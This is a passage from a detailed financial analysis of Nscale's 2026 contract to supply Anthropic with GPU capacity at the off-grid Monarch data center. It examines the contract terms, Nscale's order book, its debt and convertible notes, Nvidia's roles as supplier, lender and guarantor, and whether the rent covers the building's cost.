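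OpenAI was planning on an even larger scale. Its agreement with AMD covers up to 6 gigawatts, according to Wccftech, three times as much as Anthropic's. It also gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about 10 percent of AMD's stock, whereas Anthropic is to receive an investment from AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*. OpenAI plans a 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia for 2028 and hopes to build a 10-gigawatt one in Ohio, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. The Ohio site could require up to $500 billion in debt, and OpenAI may ask Nvidia to guarantee half of it. OpenAI is leading the design and financing of the Georgia site itself, while Anthropic mostly leaves construction and ownership to others. In early September, Wallstreetcn still considered Anthropic behind OpenAI in computing. The Ohio plan is far from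 a firm contract, so adding it to signed deals would exaggerate OpenAI's lead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also complained that summer of a shortage that forced "hard decisions" about which models to train.

### What arrives before Monarch opens

Anthropic's suppliers promised far more capacity before late 2027 than Monarch's first building will add. Amazon is due to have nearly 1 gigawatt running by the end of 2026, and Google was to add well over 1 gigawatt during the year. With SpaceX's original 300 megawatts and Volta's 133, that makes at least 2.4 gigawatts by the end of March 2027, about five times Monarch's 460 megawatts. The total excludes SpaceX's later additions, as well as CoreWeave and Microsoft, which have not published enough detail.

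Monarch's share will probably be smaller by the time it opens. AMD's first gigawatt and the large Google and Broadcom order both start arriving in 2027, followed by TeraWulf's first building. The companies have given start dates for these projects but not full delivery schedules. If AMD's first gigawatt and half of the Google and Broadcom order were running by late 2027, Monarch would add 8 or 9 percent to Anthropic's capacity under these deals.

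The August contract therefore could not ease the usage limits of 2026, and it will not help customers for most of 2027. It can help Anthropic serve more customers from 2028 onward if Nscale finishes on time. If demand has slowed by then, or more efficient models need fewer chips, Anthropic will still have to pay for capacity it does not need.

It could then use Monarch to replace more expensive computing. Anthropic has said it intends to replace short-term capacity as its long-term sites open, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to replace the SpaceX agreements first. The original SpaceX agreement costs $15 billion a year, twice the annual rent at Monarch. Monarch will probably have fewer GPUs than Colossus 1, but they are newer and much faster, so Monarch could take over much of Colossus 1's workload.

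The 90-day notice period would let Anthropic keep SpaceX's chips until Monarch is working and then drop them quickly. But SpaceX has the same right and can give notice on the first agreement from January 2027. Anthropic could then lose that capacity by early April, more than six months before Monarch is due to open.

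## September 2026: what Nscale's prospectus revealed about the contract

Nscale's prospectus of September 18, 2026 was the first document to set out the conditions of the August contract. Nscale's shareholder Aker had disclosed little more than the contract's site and approximate value that month. In the prospectus, Nscale named Anthropic as the customer, which only unnamed sources had done before, and put the payments at up to about $44.6 billion. It also disclosed that Anthropic may be able to end the contract if Nscale builds too slowly or fails to supply computing steadily. The deadlines and several other important terms are still secret.

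### The terms that are public

The contract consists of four agreements. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) says Nscale and Anthropic made them on August 25, the day before the news broke. They cover the server racks and equipment at Monarch, according to *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (金融界, 2026). Reports on the prospectus do not explain how the four agreements divide the work.

Nscale describes its long-term contracts as take-or-pay at a fixed price, but it is paid under the Anthropic agreements only if it delivers the capacity and keeps the service available, EconoTimes reported. Under at least one of those agreements, Nscale will deliver the capacity in portions, and the term for each portion starts when Anthropic accepts it.

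According to 李, who relays a Bloomberg report, the contracts also set construction milestones and strict standards for continuous supply, and Anthropic may be able to end the agreements if Nscale fails to meet either. A supply standard usually sets the share of the time that the machines must be working. A standard of 99 percent allows about 88 hours of downtime a year, while 99.9 percent allows less than nine.

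A strict standard is harder to meet at Monarch than at most data centers because the building is off-grid, so an interruption in its gas supply could shut it down entirely.

证券时报 reports that some of Nscale's contracts require it to raise the construction money first. It is not clear whether Anthropic's contract is one of them. Nscale had no binding commitments for the financing when it filed the prospectus.

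### The terms that are still secret

| Subject | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | up to about $44.6 billion | the payment schedule and any advance payments |
| Length | six years, according to press reports | any right to renew or extend |
| Construction | Nscale must meet milestones | the deadlines and any grace periods |
| Supply | strict standards for continuous service | the required level and any credits for downtime |
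| Ending the contract | Anthropic may leave if Nscale misses its targets | notice periods, fees and what Nscale could recover |

Press reports give late 2027 as the date for the first chips, but that may not be a deadline in the contract. Builders usually negotiate a grace period between their target date and the date when the customer can leave. A three-month grace period would leave Nscale little room for error in building a power plant and a data center at once, while a year would make Anthropic's right to leave much less threatening.

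The contract may also excuse some delays. Suppliers often ask for extra time when the cause is outside their control, which at Monarch could include a late air permit or late chips from Nvidia. Nscale acknowledged in the prospectus that its close ties to Nvidia do not remove the risk of late deliveries, according to 李. In an amended prospectus of November 12, it added that Nvidia does not have to give Nscale "priority allocation", according to *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026). If the milestones make no allowance for late chips, Nscale could lose the contract because of a delay it cannot prevent.

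It is also unknown whether a breach by Nscale of one agreement would let Anthropic end all four. If so, Nscale could lose the full $44.6 billion in future rent. If Anthropic could end only the breached agreement, Nscale would lose about $11 billion, assuming the four are of equal size.

It is also unclear what Nscale could recover if Anthropic left. In contracts of this kind, a customer that leaves without good reason usually owes a large fee or most of the remaining rent, while one that leaves because the supplier failed usually owes only for service already received and may claim damages. Nscale would keep the building, power plant and chips, but would have to find another tenant.

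The earlier price estimates show roughly what a new tenant might pay. Anthropic's rent works out at about $5.80 per GPU-hour, while Nscale's other customers seem to pay about $4.30 for the same generation of chips. At $4.30, a new tenant would pay about $33 billion over six years, $11.5 billion less than Anthropic. Nscale would probably lose more than that, because it would earn nothing from the building while it looked for a tenant, and the chips would be older by then.

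### What "up to" means

Anthropic will pay the full $44.6 billion if Nscale delivers all the capacity and keeps it running for the full term. As reported, the total depends on Nscale's performance, not on how much computing Anthropic decides to use. Microsoft's letter of intent, by contrast, used the words "up to" and left Microsoft free to take nothing.

Three examples show how payments could fall below the maximum, assuming that the rent is the same for every megawatt and every month:

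- If Nscale delivers 400 of the 460 megawatts, Anthropic pays about $38.8 billion.
- If the machines are down 1 percent of the time and Anthropic does not pay for those hours, Nscale loses about $450 million over six years. The contract may set larger credits than this, since customers often want a penalty as well as a refund.
- If Anthropic ends the contract after three years because of poor service, it will have paid about $22.3 billion.

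A late start does not necessarily reduce the total rent Nscale collects. If all four agreements start each portion's term on acceptance, the term for a portion that arrives six months late also ends six months late.

Nscale still gave $44.6 billion as the maximum in its November amendment, according to Dina. The companies therefore had not reduced the contract in its first eleven weeks, although Nscale was still looking for the money to build.

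### Why $103.4 billion in contracts is not revenue

Nscale's total contract value at the end of August 2026 was $103.4 billion, and two customers accounted for about 85 percent of it.

| Customer | Contract value | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | up to $44.6 billion | 43 percent |
| Microsoft | up to $43.8 billion | 42 percent |
| All others | about $15.0 billion | 15 percent |
| Total | $103.4 billion | 100 percent |

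The total includes at least two maximums, so it is closer to a maximum than to a forecast. In early September, The Energy Mag noted that Nscale had not said how much of the order book depended on construction milestones and other conditions. The prospectus showed that at least Anthropic's 43 percent of the order book depends on them.

Nscale counts a contract's full value when it is signed but records revenue only as it provides the service. At the end of August, $2.6 billion of the $103.4 billion in contracts was active, or about 2.5 percent. No part of Anthropic's $44.6 billion contract is due to become active until late 2027.

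The $2.6 billion for active contracts is the total over their whole life, not annual revenue. Nscale's contracts run for 5.7 years on average, according to documents that The Energy Mag described. If the active ones match that average, they are worth about $456 million a year. Nscale's actual revenue in the first half of 2026 was below that rate, at $140.6 million, partly because some of the active contracts had only recently begun.

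Nscale had deployed 25,000 of the 461,000 GPUs in its active and contracted total, according to Deutscher. It was running five data centers, four of them shared with other companies, and working on 11 more.

By the November amendment, the active part had grown to $6.4 billion and the total to $105.8 billion. The active part grew by more than the total, so Nscale must have put some of its existing contracts into service that autumn. This is better evidence of progress than the doubling of the order book in August, which only required signing contracts. Still, about 94 percent of the total was for capacity that had not yet opened.

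Cape Fear Advisors found that Nscale's order book was 3,133 times its 2025 revenue of $33 million. The same ratio was about 113 for TeraWulf's lease with Anthropic and about 10 for the contracts of Oracle, a much larger cloud company. Nscale's ratio is now lower because its revenue has grown quickly, to about $167 million in the third quarter of 2026, judging by the preliminary figures that Dina reported. At that pace, the November order book equals nearly 160 years of revenue, which is still a lot for a company with little experience of building data centers.

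Total contract value is Nscale's own measure, and companies can define such measures generously. American accounting rules have a stricter one, remaining performance obligations, which is contracted revenue that a company has not yet earned. It generally excludes orders that a customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. Nscale reported $56.4 billion of these obligations at the end of June, plus $2.0 billion in minimum lease payments, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Adding Anthropic's $44.6 billion gives $103.0 billion, almost exactly the total Nscale reported for the end of August.

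The match suggests that Nscale did not inflate its total by counting letters of intent or other non-binding promises. It also helps explain why the order book seemed to grow by nearly $8 billion more than the Anthropic contract was worth. The $51 billion Nscale showed investors in early August was probably out of date or counted fewer contracts, since the accounting figure was already higher in June. But meeting the accounting rules does not show that Nscale can raise the money and finish the buildings. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* makes this doubt its main objection to the order book, and it applies to either measure.

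### Does the contract give Nscale six years of secure income?

Several terms support that claim. Anthropic must pay whether or not it needs the computing, and the fixed price protects Nscale if GPU rents fall. The term starts on acceptance, so a short delay does not shorten the lease. None of the reports on the prospectus mentions a right for Anthropic to leave simply because it has changed its mind. By contrast, Anthropic can leave its original agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice.

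But Nscale has no known income from the contract until it delivers the first portion. Before then, it has to meet the milestones, install the chips and get Anthropic to accept them. It then has to meet the supply standards for six years. The fixed price could also hurt Nscale, which would have to absorb any rise in construction or gas costs that the contract does not pass on to Anthropic.

The income should therefore become more secure as the building fills up. Once a portion is running reliably, the main remaining risks are a serious breakdown and Anthropic's ability to pay. In September 2026 the $44.6 billion still depended largely on completing a difficult project, so a lender would have been unwise to treat it as six years of guaranteed rent.

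### Does it commit Anthropic to little until the building works?

Nscale probably bears the cash risk until Anthropic accepts the capacity. Anthropic owes no rent on a portion it has not accepted, at least under the agreement whose terms are known, and Nscale has to find the money for construction. An advance payment would shift some of the risk to Anthropic. If Anthropic had paid 5 percent of the total at signing, for example, it would already have more than $2 billion at risk.

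Anthropic's legal commitment is much larger. If Nscale finishes on time and meets the standards, Anthropic has to take the capacity and pay for it, even if demand for Claude has fallen or better chips have made Vera Rubin less attractive. *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (Resvoll, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own prospectus describes extensive obligations to Nscale.

The start-on-acceptance clause protects Anthropic from paying for an unfinished building, but it also lets Nscale deliver late and still charge for a full term. If a portion due in late 2027 arrives in mid-2028, Anthropic would pay the 2026 price until mid-2034 for chips that are half a year older relative to the competition. Anthropic's protection against such a delay is the right to leave, which depends on deadlines that are not public.

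### Who pays for a delay

A short delay would hurt both companies, but Nscale more. Each month that the whole building is late postpones about $620 million in rent. Nscale would eventually collect that money if the contract also ended later, but in the meantime it would owe $75 million a month in interest for every $10 billion it has borrowed at 9 percent. It would also have to keep paying its staff and maintaining the site.

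If Monarch is delayed, Anthropic would have to serve fewer customers or rent replacement capacity. The roughly 147,000 GPUs it expects there would provide about 107 million GPU-hours a month. Replacing all of them at the 2026 SpaceX price of up to $7.80 per GPU-hour would cost Anthropic as much as $215 million a month more than using Monarch. This estimate is uncertain because prices could change a lot by late 2027, and older chips do less work per hour. Anthropic could recover some of the cost if the contract makes Nscale pay for delays.

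If Nscale missed a milestone by a longer period, Anthropic could choose whether to wait or leave, and market prices would probably matter as much to that decision as the delay. Anthropic would have good reason to keep the contract if GPU rents had risen above $5.80, since any replacement would cost more. If rents had fallen to $4, it could leave, or threaten to leave unless Nscale lowered the price.

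This is the contract's main weakness for Nscale's lenders. The fixed price is supposed to protect Nscale in a weak market, but a missed milestone removes that protection, and Nscale would lose its tenant just when other tenants were paying the least. A lender worried about this would want generous deadlines, or a large reserve of shareholders' money that could absorb a fall in rent.

### The case for having two large customers

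Young neoclouds get loans by signing large contracts, which helps explain why Nscale depends on two customers for 85 percent of its order book despite the apparent risk. A bank that lends against one lease to Microsoft has to examine one contract and one very strong tenant. If Nscale filled the same building with hundreds of startups, the bank would have to judge each one's credit, and many of the startups would want to sign for only a few months. The building is also simpler to design and run for one tenant.

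Nscale's loans offer some support for this argument. On August 31, Nscale (2026) announced loans of up to $1.85 billion for its campus in Ward County, Texas, which it had planned for Microsoft, and up to $1.2 billion for a site in Madison, North Carolina. Both received investment-grade ratings, meaning a rating agency considers default unlikely. Nscale's losses far exceeded its revenue, so the ratings probably reflect the customer contracts more than the company's own finances.

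In February, asset managers including PIMCO and Blue Owl had led a $1.4 billion loan to Nscale, secured on GPUs that it needed to provide service under "multiple contracts", according to Nscale (2026). The loan shows that lenders will also finance several contracts together, though the announcement does not give the number of customers involved.

These loans are weaker evidence that Nscale can finance the Anthropic contract, because Anthropic is a less secure tenant than Microsoft and its building is larger and harder to construct. Nscale had no binding financing in September, more than three weeks after signing, which suggests that a large contract does not automatically secure financing. But loans of this size often take months to arrange, so the delay was not yet a sign that lenders had refused.

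Other neoclouds also depend on a few customers. According to 李, Bloomberg estimated in March that Microsoft and Meta provided about half of Nebius's annual revenue. Neoclouds often promise to diversify, but 金融界 argues that the figures do not support this. Nscale's dependence is therefore less unusual but no less risky, since a fall in demand for AI could hurt all of these companies at once.

### The case against

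The most obvious danger is that one customer leaves. If Anthropic left, Nscale would have an expensive building to fill. Without Anthropic, its order book at the end of August would have been $58.8 billion, with Microsoft accounting for about three-quarters of it. Nscale would then depend on Microsoft almost as much as it did in 2025, when Microsoft provided about 73 percent of its revenue.

Anthropic could also use its size as a customer to bargain. If Nscale missed a milestone, Anthropic might win a lower price just by threatening to leave. Nscale cannot easily refuse a customer that accounts for 43 percent of its order book, particularly while it is relying on that contract to raise money from banks and shareholders.

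Companies like Nscale rely heavily on debt, so their revenue growth depends on getting financing, analysts at Redburn, part of the investment bank Rothschild & Co, said, according to 李. This makes losing a contract more damaging, because if one large customer left, lenders might charge more for Nscale's other projects or stop lending for them, even though those projects had different tenants.

Nscale's two customers are also exposed to some of the same risk, because both buy computing for AI. Microsoft rents some of its capacity to AI developers and has agreed to supply Anthropic with $30 billion of computing. A slump in AI would not cancel either company's obligations to Nscale, but it would make them less likely to renew. The last of Microsoft's contracts ends in December 2033, and Anthropic's six-year contract would end at about the same time if Monarch opens on schedule. Nscale could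 lose most of its present business by the end of 2033 unless they renew or it finds new tenants.

Nscale's past revenue is a poor guide to this risk. One customer, which Nscale did not name, provided 52 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to 金融界, but that was only about $73 million. American accounting rules require a company to report when one customer provides at least 10 percent of a year's revenue, but not to name the customer. Because the test covers a single year, Anthropic will not count as a major customer until it starts using Monarch. At full capacity, the contract would bring in about $3.7 billion every six months, roughly 50 times what Nscale's largest customer provided in the first half of 2026.

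## September to November 2026: the money Nscale still has to raise

Nscale will collect no rent from Anthropic until late 2027 at the earliest. Before then it needs at least $30 billion to finish and equip the first building at Monarch. Rijo found that no lender or investor had committed to financing the project when Nscale filed its prospectus in September 2026. Nscale still had no commitments by early December, according to *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The article adds that Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale fails to raise the money, which earlier reports had left unclear.

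Nscale can't pay for the construction out of its revenue, which was about $167 million in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would take about 45 years to bring in $30 billion, so the money has to come from lenders and investors.

### Which buildings the published costs cover

The three cost figures circulating for Monarch don't all cover the same thing. The Next Web took two from planning documents: about $71 billion for the "full campus" and its power plant, of which $47 billion is for chips. The third figure, $30 billion, comes from the amended prospectus of November 12.

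The "full campus" must mean the three buildings of the first phase, because the servers for the 8-gigawatt version would cost about $400 billion.

The $30 billion covers one building. 东方财富网 specifies a single data center for Anthropic, though Dina writes that the "Anthropic campus" needs another $30 billion, which could suggest the whole site. The figure can't be for the whole site, because Nscale would already have had to find the other $41 billion.

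| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $71 billion | three buildings, their chips and the power plant | planning documents |
| $47 billion | the chips in all three buildings | planning documents |
| $24 billion | the three buildings and the power plant, without chips | the difference |
| about $24 billion | Anthropic's share of everything, at 460 of 1,350 megawatts | estimate |
| at least $30 billion | money still needed for Anthropic's building | amended prospectus |

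Based on the planning documents, Anthropic's building should cost about $24 billion, with $16 billion for chips and $8 billion for the building itself and its share of the power plant. The prospectus figure is at least $6 billion higher, even though it excludes anything Nscale has already spent.

One likely reason is that the first building's cost includes things all three buildings will use, such as gas pipelines, roads and site preparation. If the chips still cost $16 billion, the first building would account for $14 billion of the $24 billion in other costs, or nearly 60 percent. That is possible for a first phase but seems high.

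Chips may also have become more expensive since the planning documents were written. If other costs were only $8 billion, the chips would have to cost $22 billion, 37 percent more than planned. The Information's figure for Nvidia-powered servers also suggests higher prices. At more than $50 billion per gigawatt, 460 megawatts would cost at least $23 billion. Interest during construction could account for about another $1 billion.

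The $30 billion figure is the better one to plan with because it is newer, it refers to the building Anthropic is renting, and Nscale is legally liable for what it writes in a prospectus. But it is a minimum, so the actual cost could be higher.

### Losses, cash and a sudden rise in debt

Nscale lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026 and estimates that it lost $1.69 billion on revenue of $307.5 million in the first nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026). The nine-month figures are preliminary, and Nscale's auditor, KPMG, has not reviewed them.

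The net loss makes the business look worse than it is. The operating loss for the nine months was $837.5 million, about half the net loss. Interest can explain little of the rest, because Nscale had almost no debt until the summer. A more likely cause is the accounting for warrants and similar securities, which give investors the right to acquire shares on set terms. When the company's value rises, those rights become more valuable, and the company may have to record the increase as a loss even though it has paid no cash.

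In the first half, Nscale spent $189.6 million on delivering its services, not counting the wear on its chips, and earned $140.6 million from them, according to Rijo's table of the accounts. That is $1.35 spent for every dollar that customers paid. Some of this gap is normal for a company that is opening data centers, since it has to pay for staff and space before customers start paying. But Nscale has yet to demonstrate the high profit margins it describes to investors.

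Total debt was $78.9 million at the end of 2025 and $137.4 million at the end of June 2026. By September 30 it was $5.52 billion.

Most of the rise probably comes from two sources. On September 25 Nscale closed the first part, worth about $2.4 billion, of a sale of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. The remaining $3 billion or so probably comes from loans that Nscale had arranged earlier and only now began to use. Several of these are delayed draw loans, in which the lender commits to a total and the borrower takes the money in steps as the bills arrive. The borrower owes only what it has taken, which would explain why Nscale owed so little in June even though it had signed a $1.4 billion loan in February.

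At the end of September Nscale had $5.52 billion in debt and $3.58 billion in cash, so its debt exceeded its cash by about $1.9 billion. That is a moderate amount for a company with large signed contracts. But if Nscale paid 9 percent interest on all its debt, the interest would be about $500 million a year, three-quarters of its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace.

Nscale had previously written that its financial resources would last at least 12 months. In November it wrote that it would need more money in 2027, according to 东方财富网 and *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weitere Finanzierung* (Dobler, 2026). Justin Osofsky, the chief operating officer, has slowed hiring until the company lists its shares.

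Monarch also competes for money with Nscale's other plans. In July 2026 Nscale agreed to buy Anyscale, a San Francisco software company, for $1.65 billion, according to *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026). It is unclear how much of that Nscale is paying in cash rather than shares.

### How Nscale borrows for a data center

Nscale usually borrows separately for each project, and the parent company supplies the rest of the money by selling shares or convertible notes.

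Nscale set up a separate company, Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, to take the loan for its campus in Ward County, Texas. An SPV, or special purpose vehicle, is a company that exists only for one project. It typically owns the chips and receives the customer's rent, so if Nscale failed elsewhere, its other creditors would struggle to claim either. If the project itself failed, the lenders could take the chips but usually could not claim much from Nscale.

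Many of the lenders are asset managers rather than banks. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* describes this as a trend, with data center companies using private loans tied to long contracts instead of relying only on share sales.

| Date in 2026 | Type of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | loan secured on GPUs | $1.4 billion | sites in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and Britain |
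| March | share sale | $2 billion | the company as a whole |
| August | two project loans | up to $3.05 billion | Texas and North Carolina |
| by September | loans from banks and Norway's export credit agency | $790 million | Narvik, Norway |
| September | convertible notes | $3.36 billion | the company as a whole |

These add up to about $10.6 billion, although part of the March share sale was not new cash. The full amount would have covered about a third of the minimum cost of Anthropic's building, but about half of it is loans for other sites.

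The two loans of August 31 show how much lenders have been willing to lend. The North Carolina loan provides up to $30 million per megawatt at the site. At that rate, a loan for Anthropic's 460 megawatts would be $13.8 billion, less than half of what the building needs. The Texas loan is much smaller relative to capacity, at less than $7 million per megawatt of computing equipment. At Monarch's planned cost for chips, the Texas campus would need more than five times that amount. Nscale did not announce where the rest would come from.

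### The convertible notes

Nscale's autumn funding round began as a plan to raise up to $3.5 billion. TNW reported on September 4 that Third Point, Daniel Loeb's hedge fund, would lead a sale of up to $1.5 billion in convertible notes, and that Nvidia would invest about $2 billion more. A source gave Reuters the same total that day (Jayaprakash and Mehraj, 2026, *Nscale seeks about $3.5 billion pre-IPO funding, source says*).

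Nscale signed the agreement on September 15. Under it, Nscale would sell $2.1 billion of notes to a group of investors and a separate $1 billion to Nvidia in November, according to 杨. By September 25 the total had grown to $3.36 billion, and Nscale (2026) announced a round "led by Third Point". Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* that the round fell short of the $3.5 billion sought. The other investors included Apollo, Citadel and more than a dozen institutions, according to ServerNews' *Неооблако Nscale привлекло $3,36 млрд в преддверии IPO* (2026).

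The amended prospectus of November 12 showed that Nvidia had committed $2 billion, twice the amount in the first filing, according to a Bloomberg report that Dina cites. Nvidia had apparently bought $1 billion of the notes in the group sale, in addition to agreeing to the separate $1 billion.

Nvidia is therefore providing about 60 percent of a round that Nscale presented as Third Point's. The other investors together are providing about $1.36 billion, slightly less than the $1.5 billion Nscale wanted from them, and that gap accounts for the whole shortfall. It is somewhat encouraging for Nscale that investors without chips to sell were still willing to lend more than $1 billion to a company with heavy losses, but their share was much smaller than Nscale implied.

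A convertible note suits a company that is about to list because the two sides do not have to agree on its value yet. The lender waits for the market to set a price, then converts the note into shares at a discount. Early reports put the discount at more than 10 percent but differ on the details. Channel Insider's *Nscale Seeks $3.5B in Pre-IPO Funding With Nvidia in Talks* describes a cap of up to $30 billion on the valuation used for conversion, while TNW writes that the discount narrows as the valuation rises and stops changing at $30 billion. The final terms may differ from both.

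The discount is a cost to Nscale's existing shareholders. If it were 15 percent, the $3.36 billion of notes would turn into shares worth about $3.95 billion. At a $20 billion valuation, the noteholders would own nearly 20 percent of the company.

In return, Nscale can still offer its chips and contracts as security for much larger project loans, because the notes are unsecured and give their holders no special claim on those assets. The notes also stop being debt once they turn into shares. But Nscale has postponed its listing to 2027, so for now they remain loans, and the terms that apply if it never lists are not public.

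Nvidia's second $1 billion was due around November 16, in the form of notes or shares. No report had confirmed the payment by early December. If Nvidia paid it as a loan and nothing else changed, Nscale's debt rose to about $6.5 billion.

### Nvidia as supplier, shareholder, lender and guarantor

Besides its loan to Nscale, Nvidia makes the chips that Nscale buys. Before the Anthropic contract, Nscale already had contracts with customers for about 194,000 Vera Rubin GPUs. Anthropic's building should add about 147,000. Monarch's planning documents imply a cost of about $109,000 per GPU, including the equipment around it, so all of these GPUs would cost roughly $37 billion. Nvidia would probably receive most of that, and server makers and other suppliers would receive the rest.

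Nvidia became a large shareholder through Nscale's September 2025 funding round, when it received warrants, and now holds more than 5 percent of the company. Its shares carry no votes, and it will be the only holder of that class after the listing, according to Rijo. Nscale still depends on Nvidia for chips, so it probably would not want to offend it.

Nvidia's least visible role is as a guarantor. 李 reported that it supports about $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations. Such support normally means that Nvidia would have to pay if Nscale did not, so a landlord can rent to a young company while relying on Nvidia's credit. There is no sign that Nvidia has guaranteed anything at Monarch.

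Nvidia's roles reinforce each other while Nscale grows. Nvidia's loan helps Nscale buy chips, and Nvidia profits from those sales right away. If Nscale lists successfully, Nvidia also gains on its shares. But if Nscale fails, Nvidia loses a customer, its investment and the money it lent, and the landlords may ask Nvidia for Nscale's rent.

### Is the money going in a circle?

TNW pointed out in September that Nvidia would be helping to finance Nscale, a buyer of its own chips. Nvidia has also promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic could use that money to pay rent to Nscale, which could use it to buy Nvidia's chips.

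Investors may mistake sales financed by the seller for ordinary demand. Nvidia records revenue, Nscale reports a larger order book, and investors value both companies more highly, although some of the money came from Nvidia. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s. When many of those customers went bankrupt, the manufacturers lost the loans and the future sales.

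Supplier credit is common in other industries, however, and it is harmless if someone outside the circle pays for the product. At Monarch, that would be the people and businesses who use Claude. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $30 billion in April 2026, compared with a yearly rent at Monarch of about $7.4 billion. Its usage limits and expensive short-term rentals also suggest it needs the chips. Nvidia's $2 billion is about 5 percent of the $37 billion Nscale would spend on Vera Rubin systems, so most of the money has to come from elsewhere.

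Nvidia matters more than that 5 percent suggests, because project lenders want someone else to lose money before they do. If they lend 80 percent of a project's cost, $2 billion from Nvidia can support $10 billion of spending, and they might not lend the other $8 billion without it.

The evidence at Monarch suggests that demand for the computing is real, but it doesn't show whether independent lenders will finance Nscale. A loan for the building from banks or asset managers, without a guarantee from Nvidia, would be good evidence that they will. Nscale did not have such a loan by early December.

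### Jensen Huang's resignation

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, the day Nscale filed its amended prospectus. Huang had led Nvidia for 33 years, and under him it had invested in many of its own customers. Venture investors and founders expected Nvidia to slow its dealmaking after his exit, according to an article in The Information that Dina cites. The article named Nscale and Firmus, an Australian data center developer, as companies whose deals depend on Nvidia continuing to invest at the same pace.

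The resignation probably did not threaten the $1 billion due four days later. Nvidia had agreed to it in September, and a new chief executive cannot simply cancel a signed agreement.

Nvidia has not publicly committed to helping finance Monarch, but its guarantee would be an obvious way to win over lenders who doubt Nscale. In Texas, Nvidia reportedly went further, leasing the building and buying the chips that Lambda will run for Anthropic. A successor at Nvidia who wanted fewer such obligations could refuse to do anything similar in West Virginia.

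These are only expectations. Whoever runs Nvidia, the company still earns money when Nscale buys its chips. But the reasons to be careful also remain, and a new chief executive has less of a personal stake in the deals Huang made. The main effect on Nscale so far is that it can be less sure of its most generous backer just when it needs the most money.

### A rough test: does the rent pay for the building?

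Nscale has shown investors an illustrative $18.1 billion of yearly revenue and $13.6 billion of adjusted earnings, a margin of about 75 percent. Adjusted earnings normally leave out interest, tax and the falling value of the chips, so they roughly measure the cash available to repay a project's cost.

If Nscale achieves the same margin on Anthropic's $44.6 billion, it will keep about $33.5 billion over six years, or $5.6 billion a year. That is only $3.5 billion more than the $30 billion it needs for the building, and lenders and shareholders will want a return on their money.

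Rent that arrives over six years is worth less than the same amount today, because Nscale has to pay interest in the meantime. At 9 percent a year, payments of $5.6 billion a year for six years are worth about $25 billion at the start. Anthropic's rent would therefore cover a $25 billion building and the interest on it, with nothing left over.

If the building costs $30 billion, Nscale would still be about $5 billion short at the start. With interest, the shortfall would grow to about $8.3 billion by the end of the contract. The building, its share of the power plant and the used chips would have to be worth at least that much in late 2033 for the project to break even.

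The table varies one input at a time. All the results are estimates that ignore tax and assume Nscale spends all the money just before the rent begins, except in the late-opening case.

| Case | Left from the rent over six years, before interest | Value the site must still have after six years |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate: $30 billion cost, 75 percent margin, 9 percent interest | $33.5 billion | $8.3 billion |
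| Cost of $24 billion, as in the planning documents | $33.5 billion | none, with $1.8 billion to spare |
| Cost of $35 billion | $33.5 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Margin of 85 percent | $37.9 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Margin of 65 percent | $29.0 billion | $14.0 billion |
| Interest of 7 percent | $33.5 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Interest of 12 percent | $33.5 billion | $13.9 billion |
| Opening a year late, with the money already spent | $33.5 billion | $12.8 billion |

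If the site costs $24 billion, the figure in the planning documents, the contract covers the full cost in six years, and whatever the site is worth afterward is profit. If it costs $35 billion, the site would have to keep nearly half its original value for Nscale to break even. That is unlikely, because most of the money goes into chips, which lose value quickly.

The margin is the least certain input. Nscale's costs exceeded its revenue in the first half of 2026, so a 75 percent margin is far above anything it has achieved. But Monarch could do better than the company's average, because Anthropic seems to pay more than Nscale's other customers and Nscale will own the building, whereas it rents space at several other sites. Fuel should also be a small expense, since electricity costs little compared with the rent.

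### What the chips may be worth in 2033

If the building and its share of the power plant cost $8 billion and kept three-quarters of their value after six years, they would be worth $6 billion. In the main estimate, the chips would then have to be worth the other $2.3 billion, about a tenth of their $22 billion purchase price.

Six-year-old chips could be worth nothing. At a 75 percent margin, Nscale would spend about $1.45 to provide each GPU-hour that Anthropic buys for $5.80. If rents for Vera Rubin fell below $1.45 an hour, Nscale would lose money by running the chips unless it could cut its costs. It would do better to throw them out and use the power for new ones.

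If rents were $3 in 2033, the same chips would earn about $2 billion a year after running costs, and little more than a year of extra use would cover the $2.3 billion. So the shareholders' return depends largely on a price that no one can know in 2026. That price will depend on how quickly Nvidia and its rivals improve their chips and on whether computing is still scarce.

The building's value is also uncertain. Without a grid connection, Monarch is most useful to a tenant who wants a lot of computing at that site. Anthropic may renew, but it will know that Nscale has few alternatives.

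Lenders can avoid most of this uncertainty by asking for repayment within the six years and lending less than the rent could repay. Suppose they want Nscale's surplus to exceed its loan payments by 30 percent, so they still get paid if costs rise. At 9 percent interest, they would lend about $19 billion, and Nscale would have to find the other $11 billion itself.

Nscale does not have that much. Its cash at the end of September, Nvidia's second $1 billion and the $3 billion expected from the listing add up to about $7.6 billion. The listing figure comes from SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Nscale reportedly seeking $3B IPO* (2026). The same money also has to cover Nscale's losses and its share of the cost of other data centers.

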